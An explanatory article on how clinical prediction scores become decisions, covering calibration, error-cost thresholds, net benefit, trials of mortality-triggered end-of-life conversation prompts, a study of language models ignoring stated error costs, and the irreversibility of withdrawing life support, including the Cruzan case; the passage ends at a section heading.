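# Clinical prediction models whose errors cannot be undone: unequal costs, opacity and the safeguards they call for

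## How a clinical prediction turns into a decision

A clinical prediction model is a rule that turns a patient's data into a probability or score for a future event, such as death within a year or survival after a liver transplant. The rule may be a table of points that a doctor can add up on paper, or a neural network with thousands of inputs. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* (Liberski, Czajka and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of such models in intensive care to 1981, when Knaus and colleagues published the first APACHE score (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), based on 805 admissions to American units. Hospitals, insurers and transplant services now use models to inform decisions about individual patients. Some of those decisions are irreversible, above all the withdrawal of life support.

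### From patient data to a probability

APACHE II, a later version in international use, assigns points to twelve physiological measurements, including blood pressure, arterial pH and creatinine, each at its worst value over 24 hours. It adds points for age and certain chronic illnesses. Records of 5,815 patients in 13 hospitals link the total score to a probability of death. A score of 20 to 24 corresponds to a 40% risk for a medical patient and 30% for a surgical one.

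Other models make the conversion with a formula. Epic, a company that sells electronic record systems to hospitals, supplies an End of Life Care Index, which estimates whether an adult will die within a year. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status*, a study of nine emergency departments in Pennsylvania, describes how it works. Each input (a diagnosis, a laboratory value, a medication) carries a weight. The software adds up the weighted inputs to a total, LP, and puts that total through the logistic function:

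score = 1 / (1 + e^(−LP))

A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2.2 gives 0.90 and a total of −3 gives about 0.05. The result always lies between 0 and 1, and Epic reports it on a scale from 0 to 100.

According to Epic's documentation, a score on that scale is not a calibrated risk, although it looks like a percentage. Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025), in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, checked the index against the outcomes of patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. Of the 484 who scored 45 or more, Epic's threshold for high risk, 186 (38%) died within a year, so the percentage who died was lower than the lowest score in the group.

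Even a true probability describes a group of patients. In *How to use intensive care unit scoring systems*, Moralez, Amado and colleagues (2025) advise doctors to read "x% predicted mortality" as a forecast that about x of every 100 patients with the same characteristics will die.

### The threshold and the two-by-two table

A probability leads to action only when someone sets a threshold, the predicted probability above which a given action follows. In the Pennsylvania hospitals, an Epic score of 30 triggered an alert in the record system, although Epic's high-risk band starts at 45. A doctor who considers a 90% risk of death hopeless but a 70% risk worth fighting is applying an unwritten threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that the threshold must be chosen for medical, not statistical,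 reasons, because the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

An invented example makes the errors countable. Take 1,000 intensive-care patients, of whom 200 die. All of them receive full treatment to the end, so no death results from a decision to stop. A model sorts them into four groups:

| Predicted probability of death | Patients | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |
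| 20% | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The hospital sets its threshold at 80%. From here on, a "positive" prediction means a prediction of death or another poor outcome. The 100 patients in the last row are therefore positives, and the rest are negatives.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (death predicted) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Negative (survival predicted) | 110 | 790 | 900 |
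| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model's predictions were falsely pessimistic for the 10 patients who were predicted to die but survived, and falsely optimistic for the 110 who were predicted to survive but died. Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) write in *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* that false optimism can lead to treatment that does no good, while false pessimism can become self-fulfilling if nobody checks it.

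Sensitivity is the share of deaths that the model predicted (90 of 200, or 45%). Specificity is the share of survivors it left unmarked (790 of 800, or 98.75%). The false positive rate is the share of survivors it marked (10 of 800, or 1.25%), which equals 100% minus the specificity.

The share of wrong verdicts divides the same ten people by the 100 patients whom the model marked as lost, which gives 10%. (Statisticians more often report the other 90%, called the positive predictive value.) The same model on the same patients therefore has a false positive rate of 1.25% and a share of wrong verdicts of 10%. Both figures are correct, but a doctor treating a marked patient needs the second, because the false positive rate applies only to people already known to be survivors, and the doctor doesn't yet know whether this patient will survive. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues likewise call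 predictive values more clinically relevant than sensitivity and specificity.

The share of wrong verdicts also depends on the death rate. Suppose a second hospital uses the model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate, but only 40 of its 1,000 patients die. The model marks 18 of the 40 patients who die and 12 of the 960 who survive, so 12 of its 30 verdicts, or 40%, are wrong.

Overall accuracy does not show most of this. In the first hospital, the model's predictions are correct for 880 of 1,000 patients. A rule that predicted survival for everybody would be correct for 800, but it would identify none of the patients who die.

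In much of medicine, a positive result leads to more treatment. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, it classed 578 of 894 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. It classed the other 316 as low risk, and 20 of them had cancer. A false positive here means more extensive surgery than the woman needed, and missing a cancer is the graver mistake. When a positive prediction instead leads doctors to stop treatment, the false positive becomes the graver mistake, because that patient could have lived.

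### Discrimination and calibration

The two-by-two table shows how a model performs at one threshold. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds, and it is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gave a higher probability of death to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking.

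The invented hospital has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs. In 123,100 of them the patient who died had the higher probability, and in 26,800 the two probabilities were equal. Adding half of the ties gives 136,500 pairs, and so an AUC of 0.85. Real scores come close to this. Liberski and colleagues cite a Polish cohort in which three common scores had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.84 for death in the intensive care unit. For death after discharge, the same scores had AUCs of only 0.66 to 0.71, so a model's AUC depends on the outcome being predicted.

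Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The invented model is perfectly calibrated, since 5% of its "5%" patients died, 20% of its "20%" patients died, and so on. A second model could sort the same patients into the same groups but predict risks of 10% instead of 5%, 45% instead of 20%, 90% instead of 40%, and 98% instead of 90%. The patients' ranking would not change, so the AUC would still be 0.85, and a report that gave only the AUC would show no difference between the two models. But the second model's average predicted risk would be 33.8% in a hospital where 20% of patients die. With the threshold still at 80%, it would mark 200 patients as lost instead of 100, and 70 of them would survive. The share of these verdicts that are wrong would rise from 10% to 35%.

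Two models with similar AUCs can select very different numbers of patients for treatment. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of heart-disease risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham. Framingham has the slightly higher AUC, 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimates the risk. As a result, at a threshold of 20%, it selects 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2 selects 110.

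*Comparison of Four Severity Assessment Scoring Systems in Critically Ill Patients* found that 14.7% of intensive care patients at a hospital in central India died in the unit, while APACHE II had predicted 32.8% on average and SAPS II, another common score, 28.2%. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because both scores predict death anywhere in the hospital, and Liberski and colleagues warn against comparing such predictions with deaths in the unit alone. The Indian study also found good agreement between predicted and actual deaths among the patients at highest predicted risk, the group that a decision to stop treatment would concern. A score can be badly off on average but accurate for these patients, and the reverse is also possible.

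Miscalibration has ordinary causes. A model built where many patients die will tend to overestimate risk where fewer do, or once treatments have improved. An overfitted model, one too complex for its data, produces probabilities that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. Statisticians can often correct the probabilities by refitting the model to local patients, but many hospitals skip this step. Liberski and colleagues note that most published tests of intensive-care scores report only discrimination, although a doctor who quotes a risk of death to a family needs the model to be well calibrated.

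### Two kinds of black box

None of these measures depends on whether anyone can understand how the model turns data into a number. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" both for a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend and for one that is proprietary. Some models are both, but the difference matters in practice. Outsiders at least know which variables go into a complicated model if its makers have published it, whereas they may not even be able to run a secret model on test cases, however simple it is.

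The Stanford study compares one model of each kind. Epic's index is a logistic regression, which statisticians have long understood, but Epic gives the detailed description only to its customers and has not published the list of inputs. Gensheimer and colleagues therefore could not fully work out why it differed from their own hospital's model. That model is a neural network with 4,279 inputs, including phrases from doctors' notes. One phrase that lowered predicted survival was "total by", which doctors write when adding up tumour diameters, mostly for patients in clinical trials, often after standard therapy has failed. The model's developers can list the influential inputs, but many of these overlap, and the developers advise caution in interpreting the weights.

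Secrecy in clinical prediction models predates machine learning. The publication of APACHE III left out the full equation and its coefficients because they were the property of a company, APACHE Medical Systems. Liberski and colleagues list this as one reason the version was never widely adopted.

A published and fairly simple score can still be opaque to the person it ranks. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score, which decides who is offered a donor liver, uses regression models and 28 variables. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues retell a *Financial Times* report on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand, and her own liver doctors lacked basic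 knowledge of it. She learned how it treated patients like her from a web calculator that a surgeon and his team had built. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) calls this source of opacity "technical illiteracy" and lists it beside concealment and complexity. The term also fits doctors, since Beil and colleagues observe that intensivists treat even conventional scores like black boxes when they do not reflect on them. The Transplant Benefit Score is not a black box in Rudin's sense, and publishing more of its mathematics would not have helped Meredith much.

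### What a prediction can set in motion

The same probability can lead to very different actions, the mildest of which is a conversation. Epic's index and the Stanford model both identify patients with whom staff should discuss their end-of-life wishes. Predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, according to the review *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026). One randomised trial has examined the long-term effects of model-triggered prompts for these conversations.

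Another common result of a prediction is closer monitoring. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient on the ward is about to get worse. A positive prediction brings more care, so the danger is to patients whose decline the model misses.

Insurers can use a forecast of a patient's recovery to decide when to stop paying for treatment, such as a stay in a rehabilitation facility. The treatment is still available, but patients who cannot pay for it themselves lose it.

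Organ allocation has no fixed threshold. The British Liver Trust explains that, for each liver in the national scheme, a computer estimates every eligible patient's chance of being alive in five years with the transplant and without it. The difference measures the benefit, and the liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. Whether a given score is enough depends on who else is waiting that day. The health service has reviewed the scheme, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reports that work is moving on to implementing the results.

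The most serious decision is to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, when doctors stop ventilation or other support expecting the patient to die. Doctors are not supposed to let a score decide this. Moralez and colleagues rule out using intensive-care scores to set the goals of a patient's care or to choose whom to admit. Liberski and colleagues hold that a high score should prompt an earlier conversation with the family but cannot by itself justify withholding therapy. They add that no current intensive-care guideline uses such scores to drive specific clinical actions. When a predicted mortality of 90% does influence a decision to withdraw treatment, it is one consideration among several, and doctors usually apply an unwritten threshold.

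## The unequal costs of the two errors

A doctor who acts on a prediction of death may harm a patient who would have lived, but ignoring the prediction may fail a patient who is dying. Given a number for how serious each error is, the doctor can calculate the probability of death above which acting is the better choice.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the patient will die or do badly. C_P is the cost of acting on a falsely pessimistic prediction, measured against leaving the same patient alone. C_O is the cost of failing to act on a true one. Acting is a mistake only if the patient would have done well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_P. Not acting is a mistake only if the patient does badly, so its expected cost is p × C_O. Acting is better when

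(1 − p) × C_P < p × C_O

which rearranges to

p > C_P / (C_P + C_O)

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If acting wrongly is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. A patient with a 95% risk of death falls below it. Acting has an expected cost of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, while holding back has an expected cost of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95, so the doctor should hold back even though the patient will very probably die. If wrongly holding back is instead 9 times as bad as acting wrongly, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.10. A 12% risk is then enough to act on, because acting has an expected cost of 0.88 and holding back 1.08.

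The threshold also implies how many false positives are acceptable for each true positive. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) interprets a threshold of 0.1 as a willingness to accept nine. That ratio applies to a patient whose risk is exactly 0.1. Most patients flagged at this threshold have higher risks, so the group as a whole contains fewer than nine false positives for each true positive.

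The idea goes back to two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who set the threshold for treating a possible disease at harm / (harm + benefit). Harm here means the harm of treating patients who don't have the disease, and benefit means the benefit of treating those who do. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added the option of a further test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. When the action is withdrawing life support, "harm" means the death of someone who would have lived. The middle zone then corresponds to waiting for more evidence, which has a value of its own when the action can't be undone.

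The formula is valid only if p is a calibrated probability. If a hospital compared an uncalibrated score, such as Epic's index, directly with a threshold, it would apply a different cost ratio from the one it chose.

### One score, several thresholds

The formula does not depend on how the model works. The costs of the two errors depend on what staff do with the prediction, so a single mortality score needs a different threshold for each use. The ratios below are illustrative, not measured.

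| Action | Cost of acting if the patient would have done well | Cost of not acting on a true prediction | C_P : C_O | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about end-of-life wishes | Distress, and an hour of a doctor's time | The patient dies without having said what they wanted | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| Visit by a rapid-response team | A wasted visit | A decline that staff could have reversed goes untreated | 1 : 19 | 0.05 |
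| Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment | A patient who would have lived dies | Burdensome treatment continues until death | 99 : 1 | 0.99 |

For a ward patient with a 40% risk of death, these ratios support a conversation and a visit from the rapid-response team, the critical-care staff who come to the ward when a patient gets worse. Sepsis alerts belong in the same category as the team's visit, since a positive prediction brings more care. The ratios fall far short of supporting withdrawal of treatment for that patient, so a hospital that finds a model good enough to prompt conversations has learned very little about whether it is good enough for that decision.

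*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish model that predicted death within a year for 30,021 patients with heart failure, 22% of whom died. The aim was to offer high-risk patients customised home care instead of readmission to hospital. On a quality-of-life scale, the project's clinicians gave a missed death an error cost of 1.0 and a false prediction of death a cost of 0.5. They reasoned that a missed patient might have a poor end of life, whereas a patient wrongly marked as high-risk would eventually return to hospital, perhaps after a delay in treatment. If that delay were often fatal, the false prediction of death would need the higher cost.

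### Why accuracy and AUC leave the costs out

Accuracy counts every error equally, so using it to judge a model assumes that C_P and C_O are equal. To show how much this matters, the table returns to the invented hospital from the previous section, with 1,000 intensive-care patients and 200 deaths. It applies several thresholds to the same calibrated model and adds up the cost of the errors, first for a conversation (cost ratio 1 to 9) and then for withdrawal (99 to 1). It assumes that staff act on every positive prediction.

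| Rule | Falsely pessimistic | Falsely optimistic | Accuracy | Cost at 1 : 9 | Cost at 99 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 0 | 200 | 80% | 1,800 | 200 |
| Threshold 80% | 10 | 110 | 88% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Threshold 30% | 70 | 70 | 86% | 700 | 7,000 |
| Threshold 10% | 230 | 30 | 74% | 500 | 22,800 |
| Act on everybody | 800 | 0 | 20% | 800 | 79,200 |

The 80% threshold is the most accurate rule, but it is not the best choice for either action. For conversations, the 10% threshold causes half as much harm as the 80% threshold, although it makes more than twice as many errors. For withdrawal, the 80% threshold causes more than five times as much harm as ignoring the model.

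The AUC is 0.85 in every row because it does not depend on the threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. Given the costs of the two errors and the death rate, a hospital should choose the point where the curve's slope equals (C_P / C_O) × (survivors / deaths). For conversations in the invented hospital, that slope is 1/9 × 4, or 0.44. For withdrawal it is 99 × 4, or 396, which means that sensitivity would have to rise at a rate of 396 percentage points for each extra percentage point of false positives. No point on this model's curve meets that condition, since its steepest stretch has a slope of 36.

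Net benefit puts the costs into a single figure. With n patients and a threshold t,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, the cost ratio C_P / C_O, sets how much each false positive subtracts from the net benefit. At a threshold of 10%, the model finds 170 of the deaths and wrongly flags 230 survivors, so its net benefit is 0.170 − 0.230 × 1/9, or 0.144. Talking to everybody gives 0.200 − 0.800 × 1/9, or 0.111, and talking to nobody gives 0. The model's advantage of 0.033 over talking to everybody is equivalent to finding 33 more dying patients per 1,000 with no additional false alarms.

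A decision curve repeats this calculation at every threshold and plots the result beside the lines for acting on everybody and on nobody. A model is useful only where its curve lies above both lines, which for the invented model is between thresholds of 5% and 90%. Above 90% the model flags no one, so its net benefit is zero and it cannot help with a decision that needs 99% certainty.

Poor calibration also lowers net benefit. At a threshold of 80%, the overconfident model from the previous section has a net benefit of −0.15, compared with 0.05 for the calibrated version, so a hospital acting on it would do worse than one with no model. Millard and colleagues propose plotting a second curve that shows how much net benefit recalibration could recover. They also warn against comparing or averaging net benefits across thresholds without further assumptions, because the weight on a false positive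 changes with the threshold.

### Mortality scores that prompt conversations

Researchers have tested a low threshold most thoroughly for prompting conversations about a patient's wishes. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients in nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The clinics moved from usual care to the new system in random order, at four-week intervals. Every Thursday, a machine-learned model used data in the medical record to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Clinicians received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six patients with the highest risks, all at least 10%. They also got a text message on the morning of the appointment,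 unless they had opted out.

The 10% threshold implies that a false negative is nine times as bad as a false positive. The cap of six patients also limited whom the clinicians heard about, so the cutoff can depend on clinicians' time as well as on the harm from each error. Clinicians had conversations at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients under usual care and at 15.2% with the prompts.

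*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the longer follow-up, which covers 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. The rise in conversations persisted, from 3.4% to 13.5% of high-risk appointments. Of the 2,261 patients the model marked as high-risk, 795 (35.2%) died by the end of follow-up, compared with 3.4% of the rest. That is fewer than two false alarms for every death, far below the nine that the threshold allows for patients who only just reach it. The model still missed 622 of the 1,417 deaths.

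These counts from real patients give the model a rough net benefit of (795 − 1,466/9) / 20,506, or 0.031, at a ratio of 1 to 9. Marking every patient would give −0.034, which is worse than marking none. The 0.031 is an upper bound on what the clinics gained, because it assumes that every prompt led to a conversation, and most did not.

The effect on care was smaller than the effect on conversations. The share of dying patients who received chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, a significant drop after adjustment. But among patients the model had flagged, the share fell only from 8.3% to 7.2%, which was not statistically significant, so it is hard to attribute the overall drop to the predictions. Hospice enrolment, intensive-care use and deaths in hospital did not change. Conversations also became more frequent with patients the model had not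 flagged. Manz and colleagues did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

Adding more prompts achieved little. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, randomised 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. Clinicians in every group received the text reminders. Showing clinicians how they compared with their peers, or sending patients a short questionnaire, made no difference alone. Doing both raised the share of patients with a recorded conversation from 11.2% to 14.1%, but did not significantly change palliative referrals or aggressive care near death.

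Hospital studies give a more mixed picture:

| Study | Prediction and prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, randomised, 1,717 patients analysed | Need for palliative care; recommends a consultation | Consultation rate 1.44 times as high; fewer readmissions in exploratory analyses |
| Palliative Connect, hospital inpatients | Death; triggers a consultation | Consultations up 74%; the patients' own teams accepted 57% of those triggered |
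| University of Missouri, 16 weeks before and 43 weeks after | Death; alert at a score above 50% | No increase in palliative consultations or do-not-resuscitate orders |

The Mayo figures come from Wilson, Ramar and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral*. Their model avoids one problem with mortality scores, which can miss patients who need palliative care but are not close to death. *Recognising dying*, an article on AI and recognising dying patients, summarises the Palliative Connect results.

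The Missouri system is the clearest failure. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (2025) reports that records of patients' advance directives improved immediately after the launch, but this followed a steep decline. The model discriminated much worse than it had in development, and the hospital withdrew it after 16 months. Its alert threshold may have been part of the problem. If the score is a probability, alerting at 50% treats an unnecessary prompt as being as bad as a missed one, which is a strange weighting when the prompt is only to have a conversation.

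A wider review is consistent with the Pennsylvania trials. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) covered 51 studies of prompts to clinicians, with and without prediction models. Prompts roughly tripled the odds of a documented discussion, and doubled them in the randomised trials, none of which had a low risk of bias. Palliative referrals rose significantly in only five of the 19 studies that counted them. Most models never reach this kind of test. Of the 121 studies in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 21 had reached prospective deployment or clinical integration.

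A threshold of 10% is defensible only if a wrongly prompted conversation does little harm. The ethics board in Pennsylvania accepted this when it waived individual consent because the risk was minimal, and the first trial report recorded no adverse events. A greater danger is that a conversation leads to less treatment for someone who would have lived. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this from a trial of 562 patients with advanced cancer in Tennessee. A points score based on clinical guidelines, not machine learning, triggered a referral to palliative specialists unless the oncologist objected. The share of patients who had a palliative care visit rose from 8% to 44%. Within 24 weeks, 31.1% of the prompted group and 32.7% of the control group had died, and quality of life did not differ significantly.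 These results are reassuring, although a trial of this size could miss a modest effect on survival.

### Language models and stated costs

A conventional model returns a number, and the hospital chooses the threshold. A language model that answers "high risk" or "low risk" has already applied a threshold, and users may not know what it is. They can try to shift it by stating the cost of each error in the prompt. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether this works.

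Researchers gave four language models, two from the Qwen 2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1, written descriptions of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset. They asked in each prompt whether the woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low, and stated how many times worse one kind of error was than the other. They used 11 cost ratios between 20 to 1 and 1 to 20, worded the statement in three ways, and measured how the models' probability of answering "high" changed.

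According to the formula, the model should shift towards "high" as the cost of a missed case rises and towards "low" as the cost of a false alarm rises. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed both shifts when the stated cost rose from twofold to twentyfold. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers paraphrased the sentence. In most of the failures, the answers moved in the same direction whichever error had become worse, as if the models were responding to the size of the number but not to which error it described.

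Liu and colleagues could recover each woman's risk from the models' internal activations about as well as standard statistical classifiers predict it (an AUC of about 0.83). They could also recover which error the prompt had described as worse. The models therefore contained the necessary information but did not reliably combine it.

When the prompt did not state the costs of errors, all four models tended to answer "high". The largest, Llama 3.1 70B, caught 93% of the women who developed diabetes but also labelled 53% of those who did not as high risk. That may be tolerable for a screening test. The same default would be disastrous if "high risk" meant a risk of death and staff withdrew treatment in response. Models can also underestimate risk by default. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underrated the urgency of up to 52% of emergency cases.

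All four models date from 2024 and are far behind today's best. They also answered without first reasoning in text, and the study used a single dataset. Newer models may do much better. A hospital can run the same test on its own model by changing and rephrasing the stated costs and checking whether the answers change as they should.

### Objections to putting costs on errors

Every threshold for stopping treatment implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors, even if nobody states it. Stating it as 99 to 1 can look like false precision, because nobody agrees on how many weeks of futile treatment are as bad as one avoidable death. But a doctor who would stop treatment at a 90% risk of death and continue at 70% is already using a ratio between 2.3 to 1 and 9 to 1. At 9 to 1, one patient who dies needlessly counts the same as nine whose dying is prolonged, and many doctors would reject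 that if they saw it written down.

Writing the costs down also lets readers find mistakes and see which figure to change if they disagree. Yu and colleagues credited home care with a quality-of-life benefit of 1.0 for everyone who receives it, including patients whom the model marks wrongly, so a wrongly marked patient still gains 0.5 after the error cost of 0.5 is subtracted. On those figures, the hospital should offer home care to all 30,021 patients and does not need a prediction. The researchers present the costs only as an illustration, and they chose their model's threshold by a statistical criterion that includes no clinical costs.

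People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on the ratio. The invented model never predicts more than a 90% risk, so everyone who sets the ratio above 9 to 1 will refuse to withdraw treatment on its prediction alone. If a better model predicted a 97% risk, someone with a ratio of 20 to 1 would accept withdrawal because their threshold is 95%, while someone with a ratio of 99 to 1 would refuse because theirs is 99%. The formula shows which predictions they would disagree about, but it cannot determine which ratio is right.

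The costs also vary from patient to patient. When Takvorian and colleagues asked patients at high risk of death about their wishes, 62.1% of the 1,166 who responded were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Someone who dreads long dependence on machines may reasonably accept a lower threshold than someone who wants every chance. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) presents a method for hospice referral that bases the threshold on the regret a person expects to feel about each error. A patient who would regret entering a hospice too early four times as much as entering too late has a threshold of 80%.

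This objection is a reason to show doctors and families a calibrated probability rather than fix one threshold for withdrawing treatment in software. It is a much weaker objection to prompts for conversations, because doctors learn what patients value by talking with them. Many patients in intensive care can no longer speak for themselves, and an earlier conversation may be the only direct evidence of how they would have weighed the two errors.

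Finally, some people hold that no amount of futile treatment could outweigh one wrongful death. That makes C_P infinite and the threshold 1. Since no evidence about a living patient yields a probability of 1, doctors could never withdraw treatment on the basis of a prognosis. Few accept this conclusion, and the premise fails when continued treatment also puts a life at risk. If a patient who cannot recover occupies the last intensive-care bed, another may die waiting for it. Both costs would then be infinite, and the threshold would be undefined.

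Giving mistaken withdrawal of treatment a very large but finite weight avoids the paradox and keeps most of the objection's moral force. If it counts as 9,999 times as bad as mistakenly continuing treatment, the predicted probability of death must reach 99.99% before doctors withdraw. That permits withdrawal in principle but requires more certainty than a score like the invented model's can provide. Doctors could still stop treatment when a competent patient refuses it, since that decision rests on the patient's authority over their own care and does not require a prediction of death.

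## What irreversibility adds to the cost of an error

An error is severe if it does great harm and irreversible if it cannot be corrected later. Many errors have only one of these properties. If a nurse misses a ward patient's decline at midnight and a colleague notices it at two, the mistake could have been fatal, but there was still time to correct it. Removing a healthy ovary because a model overestimated the risk of cancer does much less harm than causing a death, but it is permanent. Wrongly withdrawing life support is both severe and irreversible.

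The threshold formula already accounts for the severity of an error. C_P, the cost of acting on a falsely pessimistic prediction, includes the death of a patient who would have lived, so adding a penalty for the permanence of death would count the same loss twice. Permanence matters because it removes later choices, which the formula leaves out by comparing acting with not acting as if the doctor had to decide once, today. A doctor who continues treatment on Monday can still stop on Thursday, with three more days of evidence, but stopping on Monday usually leaves no decision to make later.

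### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a planner who looks only at average expected benefits will too often choose an irreversible option, such as building on wild land, because leaving the land alone preserves the chance to decide later with better information. Economists call the value of that chance "option value".

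An invented example of a patient on a ventilator illustrates the effect of irreversibility. The patient has a 2% chance of recovery, and recovery is worth 100. If the patient does not recover, indefinite treatment has a burden of 5 and three days of treatment have a burden of 1. Death after immediate withdrawal of treatment counts as 0. A test at the end of the three days shows whether the patient will recover.

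| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw now | – | 0 |
| Treat indefinitely | 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 5 | −2.9 |
| Wait three days for a perfect test | 0.02 × 100 − 0.98 × 1 | 1.02 |
| Wait three days for a test that spots half of those who would recover | 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 | 0.01 |

If the first two rows were the only choices, the doctor should withdraw treatment. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because the 98% risk of death exceeds the threshold of 100/105, or 95.2%. Waiting for the perfect test is better than either choice. Its option value, the gain over the best choice that ignores later evidence, is 1.02.

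This value exists only because withdrawal is final. If doctors could stop treatment, still run the test and restart without loss, stopping at once would be worth 0.02 × 100, or 2, and no patient would go through three days of treatment without benefit.

The gain from waiting also depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test identifies only half of the patients who would recover, the other half die after three burdensome days, and waiting is barely better than withdrawing treatment at once. If it identifies fewer than 49.5%, waiting is worse. The gain also disappears if the test identifies everyone who would recover but wrongly predicts recovery for 26% of the rest, who then receive treatment indefinitely.

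Uncertainty is a reason to delay an irreversible decision only if waiting might reduce it, and a mortality score contains no information about that. Two patients with the same 98% predicted risk of death may need different decisions if a few more days would clarify only one prognosis.

### The argument in *Cruzan*

American judges have argued over the same asymmetry. In 1983 a car crash in Missouri left Nancy Cruzan in a persistent vegetative state, with a tube supplying food and water. Her parents asked the state hospital to stop the feeding, but the staff refused without a court's approval. Missouri's highest court refused permission because it found no clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted to stop. The US Supreme Court upheld that standard of proof by five votes to four in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dep't of Health* (1990).

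The possible error concerned her wishes, since nobody disputed her prognosis. A court might end the life of someone who wanted to go on living or prolong the life of someone who did not. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, treated the standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. He held that Missouri could place more of that risk on the people who wanted to stop treatment. If the state wrongly continued treatment, medicine might advance, new evidence of her wishes might emerge, the law might change, or she might die unexpectedly. Any of these could correct the mistake or limit its effects. A wrong decision to withdraw treatment, he wrote, "is not susceptible of correction". He compared it to ending a parent's legal rights over a child, for which the Court had required the same standard of proof partly because the decision was final.

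Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that from the patient's point of view "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". Unwanted treatment prolongs an existence the patient would have found degrading, extends the family's suffering and distorts the memory the patient leaves behind, and stopping later does not undo any of this. Brennan considered the discovery of new evidence more hypothetical than plausible. He thought patients would weigh the possibility of medical advances themselves in deciding whether to go on, so it gave the state no reason to force treatment on them.

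When treatment is wrongly continued, the harm builds up over time. Brennan was right that nobody can give back a month of unwanted treatment, but a court can still prevent the next one. A wrong withdrawal does all its harm at once, and a court can do nothing for a patient who has died. How much this difference matters depends on how fast the harm of continuing builds up and how much anyone is likely to learn in the meantime.

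New evidence emerged in Cruzan's case, though by 1990 she had been in a vegetative state for seven years and it had seemed unlikely. Later that year, other people who had known her came forward with recollections of what she had said, a Missouri judge authorised the withdrawal of her feeding tube, and she died in December. The majority's reasoning is stronger for a patient who has been unconscious for two days, because the prognosis itself may soon change.

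Brennan also warned that a rule against stopping treatment could lead to deaths. He quoted a federal ethics commission, which feared that doctors would not start a potentially life-saving treatment if they expected great difficulty in stopping it. On this view, it is reasonable to try a treatment that will probably fail if doctors are free to withdraw it later.

### When waiting does harm

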